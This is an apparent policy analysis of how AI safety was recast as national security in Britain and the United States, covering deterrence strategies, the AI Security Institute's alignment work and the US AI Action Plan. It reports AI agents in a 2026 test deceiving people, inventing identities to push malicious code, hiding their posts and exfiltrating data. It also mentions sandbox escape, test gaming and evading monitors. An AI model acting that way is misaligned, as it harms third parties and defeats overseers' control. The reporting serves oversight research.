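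Sabotage of another country's weapons programme is a closer nuclear precedent, but its record is less reassuring. The paper mentions Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, and American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's programme. Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme but did not end it, and the United States never attacked China's, which produced a bomb in 1964. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise considers it implausible that deterrence would stop AI progress permanently, though it might slow the most advanced projects for a while. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, since they do not expect the standoff to last for decades. Even a delay could be useful to safety researchers if they spent it learning to control advanced AI systems.

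*Against racing to AGI* also warns of military escalation. If developers became very good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, a rival could threaten them only with a missile strike. MAIM therefore conflicts with efforts such as the SL5 Task Force, because better security at American companies leaves rivals fewer ways to sabotage them short of war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend security against terrorists and disloyal staff, and consider defences against a superpower unrealistic. They add that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that removing them would drive talent abroad.

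Khlaaf and West object to nuclear comparisons altogether, because they see AI as a way to automate tasks or support decisions, not as a weapon in itself. That description fits a program that sorts satellite images, but it is less convincing for agents that can break into another company's servers on their own.

*Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy* share much of their vocabulary and still recommend nearly opposite policies:

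| Question | *Situational Awareness* | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|
| Who should build superintelligence? | An American government-led project, with democratic allies | No state alone, since rivals should deter a bid for monopoly |
| How secure should AI companies be? | Able to resist China's intelligence services | Able to resist terrorists and disloyal staff |
| Would a large American lead help? | Yes, because it buys time for safety work | No, because rivals might attack before they fell too far behind |

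An official who accepts that AI is a matter of national security could therefore support either a crash programme or a standoff meant to prevent one.

### Whether the wording persuades

There is little direct evidence on whether proposals win more support when framed as security rather than safety. A good experiment would present the same proposal, such as testing models before release, to two similar groups, calling it "safety" for one and "national security" for the other. Most of the evidence comes from surveys on other questions or from advocates' accounts.

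*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries, including the United States, Britain and China. People compared possible systems of AI regulation with different features, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. On average, people preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was modest for AI in policing and the workplace but stronger for military AI. Political ideology did not affect support for regulation.

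These results suggest that ordinary people may not need a security argument to support AI safety. They also make it less likely that talk of military danger automatically leads the public to support a national race. But the study did not test security wording, and an average over seven countries can hide a sharper divide between American parties. Voters' preferences also do not show how a senator will respond to a briefing.

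The evidence on lawmakers consists mostly of quotations and anecdotes. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects statements by American politicians and experts. For instance, two Democratic and two Republican senators called for a policy framework based on how likely AGI was and how much risk it would pose. These statements show that some Republicans took extreme risks seriously before 2025, but they don't show which words persuaded them.

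AE Studio claims that national security and technological supremacy "consistently resonated" with conservatives. It found that concrete examples of weak security at AI companies and of Chinese theft were especially effective, and that some policymakers then suggested more money for the US AISI. However, the company does not say how many meetings it held, and it did not test a different message on a similar group. Its staff also explained how AI works in the same conversations, so the explanation may have had as much effect as the security framing. AE Studio was also recommending government funding for the kind of research it does, which it acknowledges.

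Any advantage of security language may also have faded. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht recalls that in 2023 advocates could make a national security case to conservatives who had no fixed opinion on AI. Since then, policymakers have heard the main arguments and often consider themselves experts.

Events in 2026 suggest that a visible danger may persuade officials more than security language does. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration was embracing model evaluations after long opposing regulation, amid an uproar over Anthropic's Mythos model and growing concern about cyberwarfare. Advocates had already been making the security argument for years. The wording may still have mattered, because it let officials support testing without returning to Biden's language.

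There are also alternatives to both "safety" and "security". The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends plain phrases such as "keeping AIs under human control" in place of "AI alignment". Burnham used similar words in November 2026.

### Objections from critics and other safety researchers

One objection, which *Against Aschenbrenner* raised soon after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, is that security language encourages the race it describes. In *IV. The Project*, the chapter on a government-led AGI programme, Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive" and that he expects the programme by 2027 or 2028 whether people like it or not. But he also calls the programme the only sane option and wants America to win, so he is recommending the race as well as predicting it.

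*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how the language of rivalry can harm safety at home. If politicians equate leadership in AI with national survival, they can dismiss almost any rule as helping China. Large AI companies used this language in their advice on the US AI Action Plan. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that their strategy rejects both unrestricted development and an American bid for monopoly. They want compulsory government tests of safeguards, and partial liability for developers whose systems help people cause serious harm. They also warn that competition could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control, whereas the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit at three in a million when scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. This defends their own proposal well, but politicians can still use the language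 of rivalry without requiring the tests.

Even protecting AI companies might speed up a race. Jordan argues in *Peter Jordan's Quick takes* that if anyone could steal a new model, nobody would gain much from paying to train it. On this view, good security makes AGI a better investment. In practice, poor security has not kept investors away. Hendrycks and colleagues report that spending on AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade. Jordan's argument may hold in an extreme case, but leaving companies exposed to theft looks like a poor way to slow them down.

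Secrecy is another concern. According to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only participating technology companies would see the details of the 2026 framework for reviewing frontier models. Outside scientists could not then tell whether the reviews cover deception or loss of control. Aschenbrenner argues that some secrets are too dangerous to share, and that only dozens of people at a company need the key details of any one discovery. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends emergency reporting channels, formal ways to dissent and stronger protection for whistleblowers. These measures would help insiders report problems, but outsiders still could not repeat the tests to check for mistakes.

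Critics also fear giving control of AI to the organisations that most want its dangerous abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues' argument against a voluntary pause gives this fear some support, because they expect armed forces to want the same hacking skills that would trigger a pause. Khlaaf and West cite the nuclear engineer Starr, who observed that military organisations tend to put the regime's survival above the risks to individuals.

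Aschenbrenner answers that the alternative is to leave this power with company executives. He argues that courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas AI companies' special governance arrangements failed their first test. This is a strong argument against private control of a military technology, but it does less to address the risk that a lawful government sincerely underestimates the danger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes risk thresholds for that case that would stop development, and would let both technical staff and leaders call a pause. Those leaders would still have to respect the thresholds during a race. A Trump administration memorandum, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, directs national security agencies both to adopt AI faster and to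 test it rigorously.

The last major objection is that security language leads people to overlook misalignment, because misalignment involves no adversary. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, compares a policy that covers only misuse to checking an aeroplane's pilot but not the aeroplane. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this mistake by treating uncontrolled AI as a threat in its own right. They recommend changing a model's values during training and isolating and monitoring the model, although they consider current methods only moderately reliable.

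Governments may still define security more narrowly. In June 2026, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* described an American policy "squarely focused on cybersecurity and national security" that relied on voluntary cooperation and gave broader safety concerns less attention. The Center for AI Policy had been willing to accept an American AI Security Institute if its staff kept working on technical failures as well as misuse.

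## Whether work on misalignment survived the change

When the two governments renamed their institutes in 2025, critics expected research on misaligned AI to fade, because a misaligned system can do harm without an attacker. Meyer had suspected that the UK institute would stop working on loss of control. In 2026 Seth and Sankarapu listed the institutes' narrower remit as one sign of a "verification retreat". Defenders of the change expected the same scientists to continue the same research under another name, as Kyle had promised.

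Mandates, spending and publications help to show whether work on misalignment survived the change. A mandate, such as a minister's letter or a research agenda, shows what a government is willing to promise, but not whether it followed through. Spending is better evidence because the government could have used the money for something else. Publications show that researchers finished a piece of work, although an institute that handles secrets may finish far more than it publishes. The evidence can conflict, because how often a minister mentions misalignment may not reflect how many people the government employs to study it.

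### Loss of control in the British mandate

In his February 2025 letter to Chi Onwurah, Kyle wrote that Britain "cannot afford to ignore" risks from the models themselves. He attached a task to his concern about crime but none to this warning, so the letter allowed work on misalignment without requiring any.

The AI Security Institute set out its work on misalignment in its research agenda of May 2025. It wrote that there were "no known reliable methods" for preventing sufficiently capable AI systems from getting around safeguards and causing harm. It planned to measure how far models tend to preserve themselves or undermine the controls on them, and to check whether they deliberately do badly in tests to hide an ability. Its researchers borrowed methods from the nuclear and aviation industries to work out how such behaviour could end in disaster. One was fault tree analysis, in which engineers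 start from an accident, such as a reactor losing its cooling, and work backwards through the combinations of faults that could cause it. Another team studied ways to supervise AI models that their developers cannot fully trust.

The alignment team concentrated on honesty because a dishonest system might hide information its developers need to judge its safety, and because an honest one could help them with the rest of the research. The team wanted to prove mathematically that a system would be honest if its training settled into a stable result, and then test whether real training behaves that way. It acknowledged that honesty would not be enough, since an AI system doing research could be "honest but wrong".

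Little of this fits a narrow definition of security, but the institute's criteria for choosing subjects left it some room. One passage of the agenda covered risks that could cause severe and widespread harm *or* threaten national security, so a misaligned system would qualify if the harm was large enough. Another passage used *and* instead, which meant the institute would also need to show a threat to national security, but Kyle had more or less granted this when he said that the most serious AI risks have security implications.

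### The Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025 the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. The institute's *How to apply* invited proposals to reduce "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems". ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* (2025) reported grants of £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing credits and help from the institute's researchers.

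The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, a government grant listing, set out two priority questions. The first was how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security" even when they try to, which a security engineer would recognise as a containment problem. The second was how to design systems that do not try to take such actions, which containment cannot achieve. The institute described the danger in the language of security while funding work on its causes.

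The AI Security Institute received more than 800 grant applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By 20 February 2026, when ministers announced the grants at the close of the New Delhi summit, the fund had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, several philanthropic funds, two British research agencies, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes among the other funders.

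The fund is good but imperfect evidence that the work survived. The government did not break down the rest of the £27 million, so the total does not show how much British taxpayers paid. OpenAI and Anthropic are also helping to fund research into faults in their own products, and they have a commercial interest in the results because a model that does what its users want is easier to sell. An advisory board made up mostly of academics, including Yoshua Bengio, leads the project, which gives some protection against the companies' influence. Still, the government put its institute's name on the fund and had the deputy prime minister, David Lammy, announce the grants, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to suppress the subject.

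The fund's future is less certain. In February the government promised a second round that summer. By August the institute had said on the project's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". It gave no reason, but expected to offer other academic grants. The Budget later that year put another £500 million towards several purposes, including testing frontier AI, building cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The UK Prime Minister's Office did not say how much of this would go to alignment.

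### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing. The report includes tests of autonomy in three areas: basic skills a model would need before it could do anything dangerous, speeding up AI research, and copying itself onto other computers. The institute simplified the tasks in the last two areas, so a model that passed might still fail in the real world.

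The House of Lords Library quoted the institute's conclusion that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control "are improving". It added that experts disagree about whether or when active loss of control will become a significant risk. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that the early signs of autonomy had appeared only under tightly controlled conditions and that no model had behaved harmfully of its own accord, though the institute could not have made the second claim eight months later.

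Ministers gave this part of the research little publicity. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* listed four headline findings, on cyber security, software engineering, biology and chemistry, and the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete alone, but none on loss of control. The institute was studying loss of control and publishing results, but anyone who followed only the government's announcements could reasonably have thought it had lost interest.

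The AI Security Institute continued to publish on related subjects in 2026. In April it described placing OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the researchers' precautions, and without prompting from an attacker, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the researchers' work.

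Seth and Sankarapu raise a more basic problem. Even if testing survives, it may not be able to show whether a model is misaligned. They acknowledge that the British institute and similar bodies have expanded their testing with AI companies, but these tests mostly examine what a model does. A model that hides an aim during a test leaves the same record as one without that aim, so good behaviour cannot prove that the aim is absent. They recommend that companies also let outside testers examine what happens inside a model. The objection applies to the methods available to everyone, so the institute would have faced it under its old name too.

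### The test of July 2026

The strongest evidence of misalignment the institute has published came from a test of hacking ability. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an AI agent must solve a problem such as finding a protected piece of data. The researchers ran seven models 122 times in total. They gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, and switched off the filters developers use to block help with cyberattacks. Both choices were common practice for measuring the most a model can do.

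In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent people messages and files to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. One agent left public messages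 offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found these and reused the accounts.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the activity had already lasted up to three days. The maintainer had refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious had opened it in a secure environment. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

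The test's design limits what anyone can conclude from it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for tools. But some agents went beyond the task even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. The institute could not tell when the agents understood that their targets were real, and described its evidence on this as mixed.

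The figures in the table are also a poor basis for estimating how often Mythos 5 misbehaves. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and some agents built on what others had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The 44 runs without incident were spread across five models, too few per model to show that any of them is safer. The institute wrote that it could not yet say how likely the behaviour was in other settings.

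Outside experts disagreed about whether to call the agents "rogue". Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026), "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thought talk of rogue AI could obscure the human decisions behind the incident. In *Incident Report*, Willison (2026) likewise held the institute responsible, writing that it had "accidentally attacked other companies". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, was more worried about the agents. He pointed out that developers still cannot prevent such behaviour despite a strong financial incentive to do so. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, blamed the lack of monitoring.

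The agents' behaviour fits the definition of misalignment, even though careless test design made it more likely. Mitchell is right that the researchers asked for hacking, but they asked for it inside a simulated network. A human security tester with the same assignment would know that it did not cover deceiving a stranger on GitHub.

The incident supports both sides of the dispute over the institute's work. The institute had staff who could recognise what had happened, and it began to analyse the runs as both a cyber-security and an alignment problem. Anthropic planned its own alignment assessment of the transcripts. Yet the test's designers had relied on the models' alignment training to keep them within bounds, although the institute's own agenda warned that no reliable method for this existed. They had treated the agents as tools for measuring what an attacker could do and had not considered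 that an agent might itself act as an attacker. The institute had kept its knowledge of misalignment after the change of name, but some teams that needed that knowledge did not have it.

The institute has since promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of its tests, and checks that tasks can be solved in the intended way. It also concluded that containment should not depend on a model behaving well.

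### The American centre

The American mandate covers misalignment much less. Lutnick's examples of "demonstrable risks" in June 2025 were all forms of misuse, and he did not repeat Biden's instruction to test for autonomous malicious behaviour. But the US AI Action Plan, published the following month, included research on controlling AI systems among its priorities.

The centre's staffing suggests more continuity than its mandate does. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. His title includes "safety", the word Lutnick removed from the centre's name. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) cites two sources familiar with the centre who said it was still testing and researching frontier models, as it had under Biden. But Christiano's title does not show how much of the centre's time goes to misalignment, and the centre's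 entire funding for 2026 was about $15 million.

The centre's publications on misalignment include ten practices for incidents with AI agents, published in October 2026. These offer advice on detection and containment, not research into why models become misaligned. The centre's evaluation of DeepSeek had less to do with misalignment, because its tests of agents measured resistance to attack.

In June 2026, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, so outsiders have had less evidence about its work since then. The public might never learn whether the centre tested a model for deception that summer. The critics' prediction came true for the official list of risks, but it remains unproven for the work itself.

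### Loss of control in a cyber security bill

In Britain, ministers returned to the subject in speeches about a bill to counter hacking. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025 to protect services such as hospitals, water and transport. DSIT's *Tough new laws to strengthen the UK's defences against cyber attacks* (2025) identified the threat as "cyber criminals and state-backed actors". Companies that manage computers for the health service, for example, would have to report serious incidents and plan for them.

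Some MPs wanted the bill to cover AI as well. In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* (2026) reported that the risks could include a superintelligent AI escaping human oversight. Eleven MPs and the campaign group Control AI supported the amendment, but the government did not endorse it.

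On 12 October, after the summer's incidents, Narayan announced plans to amend the bill. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the amendments would help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks, partly by identifying and reporting serious incidents and near misses. Narayan also asked the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre to work out how to contain AI agents that cause an incident. His advice to developers, quoted in Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026), included "Investigate unexpected behaviour", which is effectively a request for alignment work.

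It is unclear how firm the plan was. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reported that the government would only "explore" strengthening the bill. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (2026) that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She also warned that the duty to report incidents might apply only to operators of essential services. That would be a serious gap for misalignment, because a hospital can report that an agent broke into its records, but only the developer holds the training history that might explain why.

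Meanwhile, the House of Lords was considering a much larger bill. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* (2026) counted 64 government amendments, and concerns ranged from foreign suppliers to a proposal to give the institute statutory powers. When Burnham's office described the bill at the start of December, the only new amendment it mentioned would commit ministers to review whether the rules should cover government services. It did not repeat the promise about loss of control, a term that had entered discussion of the bill but could not yet be tied to a clause.

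### The letter and Burnham's statement

The directors of the UK AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote in their letter to Burnham that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that on the present course AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute published the letter on 30 November 2026. Burnham read that sentence to MPs, and The Straits Times quoted it. The directors also wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months".

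Burnham read out the directors' doubts along with their warning and told the committee that the outlook was not "all doom". But the directors had described something that could happen, and he went further when the Associated Press quoted him as saying, "We're at the tipping point". A prime minister can reasonably prepare for a danger that his scientists are unsure about, as governments do with pandemics, but the uncertainty is part of their advice, and a listener could easily have missed it.

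Burnham also ordered his priorities differently from Kyle. He proposed four guardrails as the basis for the international agreement he wanted from the G20. He began by requiring that AI do what people want and that people be able to step in when it goes wrong. He then said that developers should be open about the risks and that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage them. He put keeping AI away from "bad actors" last, whereas Kyle had put it first.

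### Mandate or incidents

The summer's incidents may have revived attention to misalignment, since Narayan and Burnham spoke about it much more plainly afterwards. Ministers could no longer call the problem hypothetical after agents had broken into Hugging Face and an agent in the government's own test had tried to deceive a programmer. Narayan's plan for reporting near misses was an obvious response to such events.

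But the subject had never entirely left official discussion. In a Lords debate in January 2026, reported by Westminster Brief, a peer quoted the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, on AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", and also quoted the institute's warning of an irreversible loss of control. Sobel's amendment also came before the incidents. By then the institute had published an agenda, formed an alignment team, and had sixty grant holders working on the problem, all under the 2025 mandate.

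The incidents also did not change Burnham's language at once. In September, MPs questioned him after an Anthropic researcher put the risk of AI ending the human species within ten years at more than 10%. He acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* (2026). By the end of November he had the institute's letter and was talking about human control. The directors' advice may have persuaded him, or he may have asked them to publish it because it supported a position he already held. He had been in office only since July, and a different prime minister might have responded differently to the same letter.

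The United States is a rough comparison, since its companies had built the agents and its officials knew about the same incidents. The American centre responded with guidance on containing agents, while Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. So the incidents did not force a government to talk about human control. Britain had a leader willing to talk about it and an institute that had continued to study the problem. The 2025 mandate mattered mainly because it had left the institute free to continue that work.

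## Safety measures inside the US AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute. In the plan's three main parts, "safety" appears only in the phrase "safety-critical". Yet officials proposed research into why AI systems behave unpredictably, tests of the most capable models, and stricter checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

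Advocates of presenting safety as security take the plan as proof that safety measures can succeed without being called "safety". Critics reply that these measures are minor items in a plan to win a race. The text partly supports both views, so it helps to look at what agencies did with it over the next sixteen months.

### Three pillars and no legal force

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* has three pillars. The first is faster innovation, through research, lighter regulation and wider use of AI. The second is infrastructure, such as data centres, power supply and chip factories. The third is diplomacy and security, which covers exporting American AI, keeping advanced chips from adversaries and testing models for dangers to national security.

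The plan's introduction supports the critics. In the passages that CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, officials compared competition over AI to the space race and predicted that the winner would set global standards and gain military benefits.

The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte called the plan's contents "nonbinding policy goals" in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025). The plan sets out what the president wants federal agencies to do, but AI companies have no duty to follow it, and only Congress can give agencies more money to carry it out. Trump used executive orders to give legal force to some parts, including faster permits for data centres and a programme to export American AI.

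The six sections of the plan that bear most directly on safety contain 20 recommendations, one of which appears twice, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by a Washington research institute, counts 103 recommendations in the whole plan. The six sections therefore hold about a fifth of the total, which is more than a token amount. However, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, summarised the plan for a House committee in January 2026, he did not include safety among the three priorities he named, which were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

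### Research on interpretability, control and robustness

The section closest to traditional safety research covers interpretability, adversarial robustness, and control, the last of which the British institute also studies. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and why it produces a given answer. Adversarial robustness is the ability to resist inputs designed to make the system fail.

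The plan called for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, to start a programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness to adversarial attack with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Science Foundation. It also called for several departments to organise a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses.

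The AI Action Plan states that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood" and that developers often cannot explain a particular output. Safety researchers would agree, but the plan calls for a solution because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake.

DARPA responded with a programme called AI Forge. In January 2026 it held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. In June it published *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university researchers that discusses misalignment far more openly than the plan does.

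DARPA wrote that many AI failures are "failures of intent" and not ordinary software bugs. Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing, so an agent rewarded for closing customer complaints might close them without solving the problems. Other times, a system learns something that works in training but fails badly in a new situation, as when a military vehicle learns to follow the truck in front because that truck was friendly in every exercise. DARPA wants models that recognise when they face a situation they can't handle, and stop to ask a person.

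Another of DARPA's research problems is how to build a sandbox for an agent whose "learned goals diverge from operator intent". The sandbox's designers should assume that the agent may be untrustworthy. Since a person cannot approve every step, DARPA suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions, while software monitors the rest and auditors check samples. DARPA published this a month before OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. It also wants better tests because capable agents can learn that they are being tested and "game" the result.

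This reasonably counts as misalignment research, so supporters of the security framing can cite it as a good example. But the programme was slow to start. In August 2026 the forum's website, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. By October, GovSignals had listed a second set of problems, including how to control AI systems that do research on their own, and promised a new schedule for later that month. The government had by then defined the research well, but there was little sign that anyone had started it.

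### Tests and measurement

The White House put CAISI in charge of testing frontier models for national security risks, with help from agencies that understand cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. Officials reasoned that American models were the most advanced, so dangers found in them would show what adversaries would soon have. They also repeated Lutnick's instructions to examine adversaries' models for backdoors and foreign influence.

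Agencies have carried out this part of the plan most fully. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its agreements with companies to reflect the plan. The Wilson Center lists published assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment, made with the British institute, of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The auditors could not tell from public records whether any agency had used the findings when deciding what to buy or how to protect infrastructure.

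Trump's June 2026 order added a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, wrote that officials meant the order to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". If he is right, the order would not cover a model that had become much better at deceiving its operators but no better at hacking.

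The plan's section on an "evaluations ecosystem" addresses a more everyday risk, that an AI system will do its job badly. The White House asked NIST and CAISI to publish guidance so that each agency could test AI for its own purposes. A benefits office, for instance, needs to know whether a chatbot gives claimants correct advice. The White House also asked the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation to fund places where researchers could test systems in realistic conditions. It suggested that regulators eventually consider using evaluations when they apply existing law, an unusual idea in a plan so hostile to regulation.

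Several agencies acted on the plan. CAISI began working on evaluation methods with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government. The National Science Foundation funded test sites for farming, transport and disaster response. In July 2026 NIST launched a platform that grades models on data it keeps private, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). This should make it harder for developers to train a model on the answers.

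NIST's renamed AI consortium resumed work, with a new group on chemical and biological security. The consortium's earlier record is hard to judge because, as FedScoop found, NIST had never published details of its meetings, goals or accomplishments.

### Secure design, AI agents and incidents

One section of the plan covers AI that is "secure by design", meaning that its developers build in protection from the start. The section deals mainly with tampering, such as the corruption of training data. In it, the White House asked the Defense Department to keep improving its guidance on responsible AI, and the Director of National Intelligence to publish a standard for checking AI systems used by intelligence agencies. In a neighbouring section, it asked the Department of Homeland Security to set up a centre where operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical services could share warnings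 about AI threats.

The administration pursued some of these goals in other ways. In February 2026 Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, promised a policy framework to ensure that security "is not viewed as a friction point for innovation", but gave no date, according to Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*. Trump's June order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. The clearinghouse resembles the centre in the plan but is under a different department. NIST also drafted guidance on threats to AI data centres, which could help protect model weights from theft.

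CAISI also began work on AI agents, which none of the plan's recommendations mention. In February 2026 it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to make the adoption of agents secure and "interoperable", meaning that agents from different companies can work together (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Such a standard might specify how an agent proves to a bank whom it represents and which payments it may make. Like a sandbox, limits on what an agent may do can reduce the damage from a misaligned agent without correcting the misalignment.

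The White House wanted plans for responding to incidents "if systems fail". NIST and CAISI were to work with industry on standards for incident response teams. CISA, the government's cyber-security agency, was to revise the playbooks that agencies follow step by step after a computer attack, so that security chiefs would consult AI officials and CAISI. It is unclear whether CISA has done so.

The ten voluntary practices for AI agent incidents, which the American centre helped to issue in October 2026, fit the first of these requests well. Officials who had planned for failures in 2025 could therefore handle misalignment under those plans when it caused a real incident a year later. This is probably the best example of a security provision that came to serve safety, though the Hugging Face break-in may have contributed more to this result than the plan did.

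### Screening orders of synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order custom-made DNA by post. Someone trying to build a dangerous virus could do the same, perhaps with a chatbot's advice on what to order, unless the supplier compares each order with the DNA of known pathogens and checks who the customer is.

The White House wanted every institution that receives federal research money to use only suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA that screen orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. It called for enforcement in place of "voluntary attestation", in which suppliers declare that they follow the rules. It also asked its Office of Science and Technology Policy to arrange for suppliers to share information, so that suspicious customers refused by one company could not order from another.

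In August 2026 the Wilson Center found no public sign of either the enforcement rules or the information-sharing arrangement, though it noted that some work might not be public. A 2024 screening framework still applied, but it relied on the attestations that the White House had wanted to replace.

The delay matters more than this short section suggests. Screening works whatever model the customer used, even a downloaded one with its safeguards removed, and CAISI's testing cannot prevent people from removing them. Screening is also the only one of the 20 recommendations that would have imposed a duty on organisations outside the government.

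### Changes to NIST's risk framework

In the plan, the White House also told NIST to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies and public bodies use to find and reduce the dangers of their AI systems. More than 240 organisations had helped write the framework over 18 months.

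The 2023 version of the framework describes trustworthy AI as safe, secure, accountable, explainable and fair, with harmful bias managed, among other qualities (summarized in AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023)). The White House did not tell NIST to remove safety or fairness as such. Whether fairness stays in the framework will depend on how broadly NIST interprets "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion". If NIST removes it, a bank could still check whether its lending program unfairly rejects women and call the check a test of accuracy, but the framework might no longer prompt the bank to do it.

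NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the framework's official web page, cites the instruction and states that a revised version is in progress. Misinformation as a harm to the public is due to be removed from this general guidance, but NIST will still study it for intelligence work. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, one of the consortium's groups will work with the intelligence agencies' research arm to study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning, in order to help intelligence analysts use language models.

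The table sets out the seven provisions. Where a status is "unconfirmed", an agency may have done the work without announcing it.

| Provision | Wording used | Equivalent in earlier safety policy | Status by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | Needed for "high-stakes national security domains" | The US AISI's goal of advancing the science of AI safety | AI Forge set up; no active projects in August |
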